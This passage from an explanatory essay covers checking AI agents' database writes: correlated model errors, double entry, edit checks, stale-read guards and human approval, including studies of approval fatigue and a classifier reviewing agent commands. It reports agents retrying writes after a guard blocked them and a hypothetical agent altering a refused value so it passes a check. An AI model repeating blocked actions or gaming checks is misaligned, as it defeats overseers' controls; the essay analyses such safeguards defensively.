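The person or program settling the differences also makes mistakes. If they choose a wrong value 5% of the time, the independent pair leaves about 20 errors per 10,000 instead of 0.4, and the similar pair leaves about 62. Once two entries are nearly independent, most of the remaining errors come from settlement. Someone who defaults to the first agent's answer would lose most of the benefit, so the strict version of double entry has a third person check the source.

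The pooled rates suggest that typists' entries are much less independent than assumed in the first column. If single entry leaves 29 errors per 10,000, independent typists who chose the same wrong value 10% of the time would leave about 0.01 per 10,000, but the pooled rate for double entry is 14. These figures come from different studies, so they don't measure the same work before and after a second entry. Even so, a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that typists share some errors, perhaps because of illegible handwriting, or that people settle differences wrongly.

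### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the last factor in the formula, using two public collections of test results. In the first, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In the second, from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

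Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also tended to agree on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both agents with more accurate ones should reduce errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may pass the comparison.

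Models from different suppliers can still give the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Two agents should be less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance in the storeroom than on a multiple-choice question, because a quantity field accepts thousands of numbers and a multiple-choice question has only a few options. But agents don't pick quantities at random. The delivery note shows a 12 and a 10, and an agent that fails to multiply them will probably enter one of the two, so both agents could enter the same wrong number.

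The middle factor, the chance that the second entry is wrong when the first is, depends on the correlation between errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied "false agreement", in which two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models on five datasets. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

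P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the study's worst case, when the researchers adjusted for models' tendency to say yes, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. This comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

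This result may understate the benefit for agents that are usually right. In the study, correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, because the models made enough errors for many to overlap by chance. At low error rates, chance overlap almost disappears. Dividing the formula by *p* gives

P(second is wrong, given first is wrong) = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

If two agents each have an error rate of 2%, the chance that one errs on an entry the other got wrong is 37% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36 and 27% when it is 0.26. If using a second model family lowered the correlation by that much, it would remove about a quarter of the residual errors. But 27% is still far above the 2% expected from independent agents, and a correlation measured on true-or-false claims may not hold for stock entries.

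Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about two claims that couldn't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. With the bias towards yes removed, this method found 30% to 78% of the models' false agreements, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim. A storeroom could ask each agent two separate questions, whether the note supports 12 vials and whether it supports 120, and distrust any agent that says yes to both.

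Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers instead of pairs of entries. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

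The gain might be due to GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. On the 29 pieces where the data allow a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The 56.7% and 42.7% are also the highest results among the possible combinations of runs. Mixed pairs ranged from 45% to 57%, and pairs of Claude reviews from 30% to 43%. A program decided whether a review had identified an error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

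The two reviewers still missed many of the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. Independent reviewers with those success rates would together have found about 96, but this pair found 85. Song also found that the smallest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than a fresh review by Claude, so using a different model helps only if that model is also a good reviewer.

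### The American Medical Directory

*The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent comparison of machine and double-entered data. The 1912 and 1921 editions of the directory list US physicians under the name of their town, in short abbreviated entries with details such as birth year, medical school and year of licence. The editions contain roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries respectively. In 2022, two workers separately transcribed every entry, and a third reconciled their versions.

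The researchers compared this transcription with several automated methods. Most began with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. One method gave the text and the page images to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. For another, coding agents wrote a parser, a conventional program that follows fixed rules. A third gave only the text to an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers also combined the Gemini and parser results, using fixed conventions to choose between conflicting values.

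In the table, recall is the share of manually transcribed records that a method also found, and precision is the share of the method's records that matched a manually transcribed one.

| Method | 1912 precision | 1912 recall | 1921 precision | 1921 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, images and OCR text | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Parser, OCR text | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini and parser combined | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
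| DeepSeek, same OCR text | 97.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek, different OCR text | 96.5% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 92.7% |

Combining two methods left fewer records unmatched than either did alone. In 1921, the parser left 3,169 of the transcribed records unmatched and the combination left 2,135, about a third fewer. In 1912, the reduction was only about a sixth. No third person returned to the page to settle the differences, so strict double entry might have done better.

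The study's counts also show how often the two methods were both wrong. The table covers four fields in the 1921 edition, for records in the combined data that matched the transcription. The last column, calculated from the other counts, shows how often both methods would disagree with the transcription if their disagreements were independent.

| Field | Parser disagrees | Gemini disagrees | Both disagree | Expected if independent |
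|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 445 | 1,957 | 64 | 8 |
| Graduation year | 1,346 | 3,149 | 118 | 36 |
| Licence year | 654 | 5,796 | 120 | 37 |
| Medical school | 1,458 | 7,424 | 318 | 92 |

In both editions, the two methods both disagreed with the transcription in the same cases three to ten times as often as they would have if their disagreements were independent. For medical schools in 1912, Gemini disagreed in 62% of the cases where the parser did. The disagreements overlapped even though a language model and a fixed program are very different methods. Some of the overlap may come from faded or ambiguous print that no reader could read reliably.

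Some of the disagreement may also come from mistakes by the typists, who worked from poorer scans than the software did. If the transcription has the wrong birth year and both machines have the right one, the table counts a double disagreement. For this reason, Dahl and colleagues describe all their results as agreement, not accuracy. In the simplest case, with independent errors that never coincide, 98% agreement could mean a 2% error rate for the machine and none for the typists, or 1% for each.

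The combined methods were not fully independent, because both used the same OCR text. Gemini read the page images for most biographical details but used the text to identify towns and names. If the OCR software turned a 3 into an 8, every method that relied on the text could repeat the error, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Only the final method in the first table used OCR from a different program. Its recall was 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the shared text, so a more independent second reading may have to come from a less accurate tool.

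Headings caused another kind of shared error. Each physician's entry omits the town, which appears once above the group, sometimes in another column or on the previous page. If the software misses a heading, it may assign every physician below it to the wrong town. For 1921, Gemini's results agreed with 86% of the transcribed towns, compared with 96% for the parser and 97% for the combination. A delivery note can cause the same problem if it lists the supplier or unit only once, at the top. Two agents that start from the same badly divided text would both get every line wrong, so the second agent should find the heading itself.

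A second reading helped little with the county field. Combining the methods raised recall for 1921 from the parser's 89.8% to 91.0% but lowered precision from 95.1% to 90.9%. A separate rule for cleaning up county names then raised both to about 97%. The researchers had chosen that rule by comparing candidates with the transcription, so it might work less well on new data.

Manual transcription cost €14.70 per page, while the OCR and Gemini cost an estimated €0.03, about 440 times less. The lower figure excludes developing the software and reviewing its results. Even so, an organisation that could not have paid for a second typist can afford a second machine reading.

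### Making the second entry more independent

Rewording the prompt is probably the weakest change. Song's experiment scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Withholding the original request from the outside reviewers changed their average scores by between −0.2 and +3.0 points out of 100, and Song did not test whether these changes were more than chance. Starting a fresh session didn't make a clear difference either. Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. But a second round of review in that conversation scored only 21.7, significantly below the fresh session. A second agent should at least start without the first agent's answer or reasoning.

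A prompt may help more if it changes the task. The first agent could enter the total number of vials, while the second enters the number of boxes and the number of vials per box. A program would then multiply the second agent's numbers, so that agent couldn't forget to convert boxes into vials. Both agents could still misread the same number or count a damaged box that the storeroom's rules exclude.

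Using a different model for the second entry offers a moderate gain. It may avoid some errors that come from one model's training, but the studies by Kim, Gorbett and their colleagues suggest that the two models will still share many errors. The second model's accuracy also matters, and an organisation should test the particular pair it plans to use.

Having each agent read the input separately removes a source of shared mistakes. The second agent should open the original note rather than text or a summary from the first agent, and ideally use different OCR software. If both agents query the same faulty interface and receive 1,000 of 10,000 records, they will agree on the wrong total even if they use different models. A separate query, or the complete original file, could reveal the missing records.

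*A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* describes a survey that used this approach. Health workers typed the questionnaires into an online system, a technical team scanned the same forms, and staff settled any disagreement by checking the paper form. After a tenth of the sample, the two versions differed in 2.67% of answers. A person who misreads a tick and a scanner that misses a faint mark are likely to make their mistakes on different forms.

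When documents have a regular format, plain code can make the second entry even more independent of the first. A parser that finds the number of boxes and the box size on a supplier's standard delivery note applies the same rule every time, so a plausible but wrong interpretation won't change its output. But it may fail completely when the supplier changes the layout. If the same model writes the parser and makes the first entry, both may contain the same mistake, so someone should test the parser on notes with known answers.

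None of these studies compares all four changes on the same set of writes, so this ranking is a judgement. An organisation can test its own pair of agents by giving both of them old documents whose correct values it knows, then counting how often they make the same mistake. For live data, it should sample values on which the agents agreed and check them against the source, because reviewing only the differences would never find a shared error. With the two similar models in the invented example, a sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one shared error.

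## Rules that test a write automatically

Rereading the delivery note takes time or money for every entry. Once written, a programmed rule takes almost none to run, because it compares the value with limits or other stored data instead of the note. It can therefore reject an impossible number of vials, but it can't determine which of the possible numbers the supplier delivered.

### Edit checks in clinical trials

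In ASPREE, a trial of daily aspirin in 19,114 older people, staff entered the first 1,000 participants' baseline data in simple web forms with few checks. For the rest, they used a new system that warned them about missing or out-of-range values and would not assign a treatment to an ineligible participant. Lockery, Collyer and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming challenges to data quality in the ASPREE clinical trial*, report that the share of baseline values needing a query fell from 0.14% to 0.04%. The share of values missing through staff error fell from 0.3% to 0.01%, and the share of participants enrolled by mistake fell from 0.4% to 0.08%.

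The checks may not explain all of the improvement, since the new system also helped staff with bookings and follow-up, and staff gained experience during the trial. The choice of outcome is a bigger problem, because queries were raised for missing and out-of-range values, the same errors the checks detect. A wrong blood pressure within the permitted range raised no query under either system. Lockery and colleagues count 96.6% of the trial's values as within range or confirmed as correct, but that figure includes any wrong values that fell within range.

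Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, compared a database with the original paper questionnaires. One data manager had typed in 6,446 questionnaires from a Greek health survey. Programmed filters flagged unlikely values, and staff checked these against the forms. The staff also checked 800 questionnaires chosen at random.

| Field | Values flagged by the filter | Wrong among flagged values | Values checked at random | Wrong among random values |
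|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 416 | 11 (2.6%) | 800 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Number of children | 223 | 12 (5.4%) | 800 | 9 (1.1%) |
| Age at marriage | 336 | 5 (1.5%) | 424 | 15 (3.5%) |

The filters identified errors better than random checks did for the first two fields. Random checks did better for age at marriage, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The random sample also gives a rough estimate of the share of errors the filter caught. If 3.5% of all 3,462 ages at marriage were wrong, there were about 120 errors, and the filter found five of them, or 4%. The same calculation for the number of children gives about 20%. Both estimates are based on only a few errors, but they suggest that most typing mistakes in these fields produced believable numbers.

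Edit checks still account for many of the corrections in trials. In the trials that Sheetz and colleagues analysed, automatic queries led to about 38% of all corrections. *Achieving Optimal Patient Data Quality* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2013) puts the share at 48.8% across more than 6,000 studies, though Medidata, which wrote the article, sells the software that runs the checks. The share also depends on how many rules a team writes. In the cancer study described in *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection*, automated checks raised only 135 of 5,752 queries, and the sponsor's staff raised the rest by hand.

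There is less evidence on how many errors remain after the checks. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, found an average of 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields between source and database, far below the pooled rate of 657 that Garza and colleagues give for abstraction. Checks at entry may explain part of the gap, but the two figures come from different trials that counted errors differently.

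### Six kinds of rule

A database can store rules, called constraints, and refuse any write that breaks one, whichever program sent it. An organisation can also put rules in the application that handles the agent's requests. These can be more complex, but the agent bypasses them if it reaches the database by another route.

| Kind of rule | Storeroom example | A write it stops | Does the wrong entry of 12 vials pass? |
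|---|---|---|---|
| Type or format | The quantity is a whole number | "12 boxes" | Yes |
| Range | The quantity is between 1 and 2,000 | −120 | Yes |
| Agreement between fields | The delivery date is not before the order date | A delivery dated last year by mistake | Yes |
| Reference to an existing record | The drug code is in the catalogue | An invented code | Yes |
| Duplicate detection | Each line of a delivery note has one entry | A second entry of 120 vials | Yes |
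| Condition at commit | The order is still open when the write takes effect | A delivery booked to a cancelled order | Yes |

A rule that checks data types would have rejected the text "False" that left an email auto-reply switched on. Format rules are particularly useful for dates, because 03/04/2026 can mean March 4 or April 3. *Application of the research electronic data capture (REDCap) system* describes a project in which Nigerian sites and their partners used different date formats, so the database required everyone to enter dates as year, month, day. The rule prevents mixed formats, but an agent can still convert a date wrongly and submit it in the right format.

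Reference rules have a similar gap. ASPREE's system checked each participant's study medication code as staff typed it, which can stop a mistyped code. But in a storeroom, the agent might pick a real code for the wrong drug, and the rule would accept it because that code is also in the catalogue.

A rule against duplicates needs a reliable way to recognise the same event. The storeroom can use the supplier's name, the note number and the line number, but the rule will then refuse a corrected note sent under the old number. Without such a number, the software has to guess from similar details. In the registry described in *Establishment and initial implementation of the Australasian Pelvic Floor Procedure Registry*, staff look for duplicate patients at a later stage, when they also compare surgical notes with what patients report.

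All six rules run when a write arrives, so none of them can detect a delivery that the agent never entered. A nightly program could list overdue orders that have no receipt. Rules that test one request at a time also miss faults that only a sequence of requests reveals, as *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the storeroom has 150 vials, two withdrawals of 100 may each be acceptable alone, but together they exceed the stock.

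### Rules that would stop the 12 vials

The entry of 12 vials passes every rule in the table because it is a believable quantity of a real drug on a real order. To stop it, a rule would have to use other information about this delivery.

One option is to base the limits on the drug's past deliveries. ASPREE's system flagged a change between visits if it was more than three standard deviations from the average change. In the earlier example, the average delivery is 100 vials and the standard deviation is 40, so a three-deviation rule sets the lower limit at −20 and can't flag any delivery as too small. A two-deviation rule sets the lower limit at 20 and catches the entry of 12, but it would also flag about 5% of correct deliveries if their sizes follow a normal distribution.

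The purchase order is better evidence. If the hospital ordered 120 vials, a rule that compares the order with the agent's entry blocks an entry of 12. But suppliers sometimes send only part of an order, which also triggers the rule. Suppose the agent makes this mistake in 100 of 10,000 deliveries, and 8% of the others are partial. The rule then raises 892 alarms, of which 11% are real. The storeroom could let the agent mark a delivery as partial to avoid the alarm, but an agent that mistook 120 vials for 12 would probably mark that delivery as partial too.

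A third rule requires every quantity to be a multiple of 10, because the catalogue lists 10 vials per box and the supplier ships only whole boxes. This rule stops the 12 and accepts a genuine partial delivery of 60. It fails when the number of boxes is also a multiple of 10, as when the agent records 10 boxes as 10 vials. If every delivery size from 1 to 20 boxes is equally likely, the rule stops 90% of errors in which the agent records boxes as vials.

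It may be simpler to have the database do the multiplication. The agent would enter 12 boxes, and the database would look up the pack size and store 120 vials. In ASPREE, staff similarly entered each blood pressure reading and the system calculated the average. But a wrong pack size in the catalogue would make the record of every delivery of that drug wrong, so someone has to check the catalogue carefully.

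### When the record changes before the write

An agent can also calculate the right value from a balance that then changes before the agent writes the result, a problem called a stale read. Suppose the agent reads a balance of 30 vials and adds the 120 that arrived to get 150. Before it writes that total, a pharmacist takes 10 vials and the balance falls to 20. The agent then writes 150, although the correct balance is 140.

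The storeroom can prevent this error by having the agent add 120 to the current balance instead of replacing it. That doesn't help when the agent's decision depends on what it read, for example if it places an order because nobody else has. Agents are more exposed to this problem than ordinary programs because a model may take seconds or minutes to decide what to do with the data it has read.

Rereading the record just before the write reduces the chance that it changes in between, but doesn't eliminate it. A conditional write is safer. The request includes a condition, and the database tests it and stores the value in a single step. If the condition is false, nothing changes. The organisation has to decide what the condition should be.

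*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three answers in a test called ShiftGuard. In the paper's main example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows the promotion. The record's version number is 17 and rises by one whenever the record changes.

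Three guards can protect the write. A global guard blocks it if anything in the database has changed since the agent read from it. A version guard blocks it if this record has changed, and a condition guard blocks it only if one of the facts that make the promotion safe is no longer true.

| Change before the write | Is promotion still safe? | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
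| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes; version becomes 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note changes elsewhere; version stays 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

### Results of the ShiftGuard test

Zheng and colleagues wrote such conditions for 16 operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting access to a system, and ran them on the PostgreSQL database. A script sent the correct request, and in most trials a second program changed the data just before the write. Each guard faced 3,520 trials: 1,600 with a change that made the write unsafe, 1,600 with a harmless change and 320 with no change. A separate program then checked the stored results.

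| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes under the declared conditions | Undeclared hazards missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0.13 ms |
| Version | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0.10 ms |
| Condition | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 ms |

With no guard, all 1,600 unsafe writes went through. They also all went through when the software checked the record and wrote to it in separate steps, because the test deliberately used the worst case, in which the second program changed the record between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check resulted in unsafe writes.

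The 80% reflects the design of the test, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the agent's record. The version guard blocked the write in all of those cases and in none of the other 320, where the change altered something else. In a real database, the rate would depend on how often other people make harmless edits to the same record. In a further test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of writers making harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. At the 70% setting, the agents safely completed 78% of attempts with the condition guard, 34% with the version guard and 4% with the global guard.

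All three checks took a fraction of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce a request. An unguarded write took 0.22 milliseconds, longer than a write with any of the three checks, probably because a blocked write stores nothing. Two standard database methods, locking the record and detecting conflicts between transactions, also prevented every unsafe write without blocking any write needlessly. They took 0.52 and 0.68 milliseconds.

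### Who supplies the version number

A version guard requires the version number of the record the agent read. The agent can include this number in its request, or the software can save it when it gives the agent the record. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods by replaying 3,456 requests from three language models. When the guard used the agent's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the software's.

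The errors arose because models sometimes gave a different version number from the one they had seen. If an agent reads version 17 but puts 18 in its request, and a failed validation then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead. Phi-4-mini misstated the version in 43.7% of its requests, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and at most 1.1% of their decisions ended in unsafe writes.

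Most of the models in the study were small. The 4.9% came from Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and even the largest model in the other tests, Gemma4-31B, can run on an organisation's own hardware. A leading model would probably copy a two-digit number more reliably, so the 4.9% is a poor estimate for one. But there is little reason to rely on any model for this, since software can store the number without error. The main comparison of the three guards used scripted requests, so model size doesn't affect it.

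The researchers also tested what agents do after a guard blocks them, by showing four small models 1,839 blocked requests that were no longer safe to repeat. When the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the same write again 48.2% of the time. Giving them the current record lowered this to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition and its current value lowered it to 1.6%. So an error message such as "order 4417 was cancelled at 10:42" should work better than "write refused". The guard still has to test the second attempt, because no message stopped every repeat.

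### How incomplete rules fail

The condition guard allowed no unsafe writes when its conditions covered the danger. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that the conditions didn't cover. In one, an approval expired before the agent granted access, and in another, a different program promoted a newer snapshot first. The guard let the unsafe write through in every trial of all five.

The cruder version and global guards did better here. Both blocked the writes in the three hazards that changed the agent's own record, without any information about why the change mattered, but missed the two that involved changes in other tables. A condition guard prevents needless blocks but requires a complete list of dangers. An organisation could instead list the fields it knows to be harmless, such as the date of the last audit, and block the write after a change to any other field in the record.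 In this test, that would have stopped three of the five hazards and still allowed the promotion after the audit update.

The researchers removed the conditions one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the policy condition, the guard missed every case in which someone had withdrawn permission. Without the condition on the record's status, it missed 81% of the cases in which the agent had read an outdated status. Removing the integrity condition made no difference, because the rule against repeating a completed action happened to cover the same cases. An organisation could easily conclude that the integrity condition is useless and delete it, then lose the protection when it later changes the rule against repeated actions.

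A condition can also fail because it tests the wrong data. When the guard read permissions from a stored copy that was not always up to date, it missed every withdrawal of permission, as if it had no policy condition. The storeroom would have this problem if it checked a supplier's approval against last night's list.

Conditions that involve two tables are the hardest to get right. One of the 16 operations deletes a file that no other record refers to. In the undeclared hazard, another program adds a reference to the file just before the deletion. Zheng and colleagues added a search for references to the deletion request. The search worked when the new reference was already in the database, but it failed in all 100 trials where the two writes overlapped, because it could use a view of the data from before the reference took effect. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record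 first, so that one had to wait for the other. This prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The same overlap would occur in a storeroom if an agent removed a discontinued drug from the catalogue while a nurse was ordering it. The lock works only if every program that creates orders uses it, so whoever maintains the agent can't solve the problem alone.

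### Who writes the rules

In ASPREE, a committee of experts set the permitted ranges based on what is physically plausible. In the REDCap project, clinical investigators and statisticians defined the allowed values. The storeroom's rules similarly need both a pharmacist, who knows how suppliers pack each drug, and a programmer, who knows which other programs can change the record.

A language model could draft the rules, but Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which models inferred incomplete conditions. Their own test probably overstates how well the condition guard works, because they developed both the guard and the program that judged it for the same 16 operations. An organisation that writes rules for its own work has no such program to check them against, so it will find some of the missing conditions only after a wrong write has been made. It therefore has good reason to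 trace each known error back to the rule that could have stopped it.

### False alarms

Range rules can produce many false alarms. In the first phase of the Greek survey, the filter for height flagged 728 of 2,884 entries for being below 140 or above 195 centimetres, but only 28 of them were typing errors. A quarter of the population should not fall outside that range, so the forms themselves probably contained many blank or mistaken heights. These counted as false alarms because the data manager had copied them faithfully.

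General-purpose rules for agents have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which such rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one set of tests, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If a storeroom's rules flagged wrong and correct writes at these rates, and 1% of all writes were wrong, only 2.4% of the flagged writes would be wrong.

Each alarm takes someone's time. ASPREE's staff needed 4 to 6 minutes per query, so the trial's 19,787 queries took roughly 1,600 hours, even though the researchers had expected far more queries for a trial of its size. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the quality of drug research or simply increasing its cost?*, examined sponsors' queries in three early-stage trials and judged them an inefficient way to find discrepancies. In *Take a risk management view of data compliance cleaning*, a data specialist named Howard complains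 that electronic systems let people "query absolutely everything, and we often do".

People who see 25 false alarms for every real one will tend to dismiss every alarm or ask someone to switch the rule off. Garza and colleagues suggest that this "alert fatigue" may make on-screen data checks impractical in patient records, where warnings about a patient's treatment often have to take priority. These studies measure the burden of alarms but not how often it leads staff to disable a rule, so the size of that risk is unknown.

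The ASPREE team adjusted a rule's range after a reasonable number of queries under that rule had turned up no typing errors. Storeroom staff could do the same by recording how many alarms each rule raised and how many were real. Before relaxing a limit, they should test the new one on past errors to see which would now pass.

Sources disagree about the value of rules that never raise an alarm. Barrett's *Is 90% of All Data Collected Rubbish?* cites a speaker who said that 40% of validation checks generate all the queries and took this as a sign that the rest test unnecessary data. Medidata's article compares idle checks to cheap insurance. Medidata's view seems more sensible for agents, because a new model or document layout can lead to errors that never occurred before, and an idle rule takes up nobody's time.

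Rules can also vary in strictness. In clinical trial software, a hard check prevents the user from continuing, while a soft check only displays a warning. *Risk-based Clinical Data Management* (Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues, 2025), a draft chapter of the data managers' handbook, recommends concentrating edit checks on critical data and watching the rest for unusual trends. By that standard, the storeroom would use hard checks for drug codes and quantities, and review delivery times once a month.

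Soft checks need some adjustment for agents, because a clerk who sees a warning can look at the boxes, while an agent may simply confirm its own reading. Hard checks can lead an agent to replace a correct value with a wrong one. If the limit is 2,000 vials and 2,400 arrive, an agent trying to finish its task might record 2,000, which would pass the check. The software should therefore keep the first value it refused, and a person should review any entry that an agent changed in response to a rule.

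## Approval by a person

An organisation that doesn't want an agent to write alone usually has a person approve each change. The agent proposes a write, the person accepts or rejects it, and the application commits only accepted writes. In the storeroom, the request might read "Record delivery: 12 vials". A reviewer who reads only this request has almost no chance of noticing the mistake.

### How many faults inspectors miss

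Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields as a reason to expect that looking over scanned forms catches fewer errors than programmed checks. They take the range from five works published between 1966 and 1994, which cover equipment, chest X-rays, visual search and human reliability in general, but not changes to a database. One of these, a 1975 book by Drury and Fox, is also the source of the 20–30% error rate that *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives for most inspection tasks.

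An error rate of 20–30% could mean that inspectors misjudge a quarter of all items, or that they miss a quarter of the faulty ones. *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) reports an experiment from the same period in which these two rates differed widely. Nine trained inspectors examined computer chips under a microscope for a few seconds each. About 18% of the chips had a visible fault. The inspectors accepted 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the good ones, so 6% of all their decisions were wrong. When the researchers left out borderline chips, the share of faulty chips accepted fell to 16.5%.

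Inspectors missed about 6% of the chips with too little clearance at the edge, but 56% of those where a feature was too narrow or touched its neighbour. The share of wrong writes that reviewers miss probably varies as much with the type of error. Inspectors also tended to make the same decision when they saw the same chip again, so asking one reviewer to check a write twice may add little.

### When errors are rare

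About one in six of the chips the inspectors examined was faulty. If an agent gets 50 writes in 10,000 wrong, its reviewer sees one wrong write in every 200. At one request a minute, that is one every three hours and 20 minutes on average.

Inspectors' error rates change with the quality of the items they receive, according to *Integrating human factors models into statistical quality control*, so a catch rate of 77% may not hold when people review the work of an agent that is nearly always right. Schoonard and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over half-day sessions, but the steady supply of faulty chips may have kept the inspectors alert. See and colleagues give a recommended limit of two hours of continuous inspection because attention declines. They add that people become ineffective at detecting faults when only one part in a million is faulty, and that automation can make the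 problem worse by having inspectors watch a machine instead of actively inspecting.

### What an approval rate of 97% means

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

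The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. As Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer should approve. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 writes are wrong. The table compares four imaginary reviewers, one of whom performs as well as the chip inspectors.

| Reviewer | Writes approved | Wrong writes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 99% | 100 |
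| Performs like the chip inspectors | 97% | 77 |
| Rejects 3% of writes at random | 97% | 3 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

Two of these reviewers approve writes at the same rate, although one catches about 25 times as many errors as the other. The perfect reviewer approves more writes than either of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, but they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

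A planted error is a much better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

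The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic makes Claude Code and published these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with their own data at stake might do better. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than an entry of 12 vials instead of 120.

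Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who get through 50 requests may also be the ones who click faster from the start.

Frequent approval requests lead many people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests disabled. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, which measured how people respond to a stream of mostly routine requests, not how well they can examine one important change.

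### Automation bias among physicians

Even a reviewer who reads every request may trust the agent too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on this bias in aviation, medicine and the military. The research attributes the bias to limited attention and finds that people are especially likely to skip their own check under a heavy mental load.

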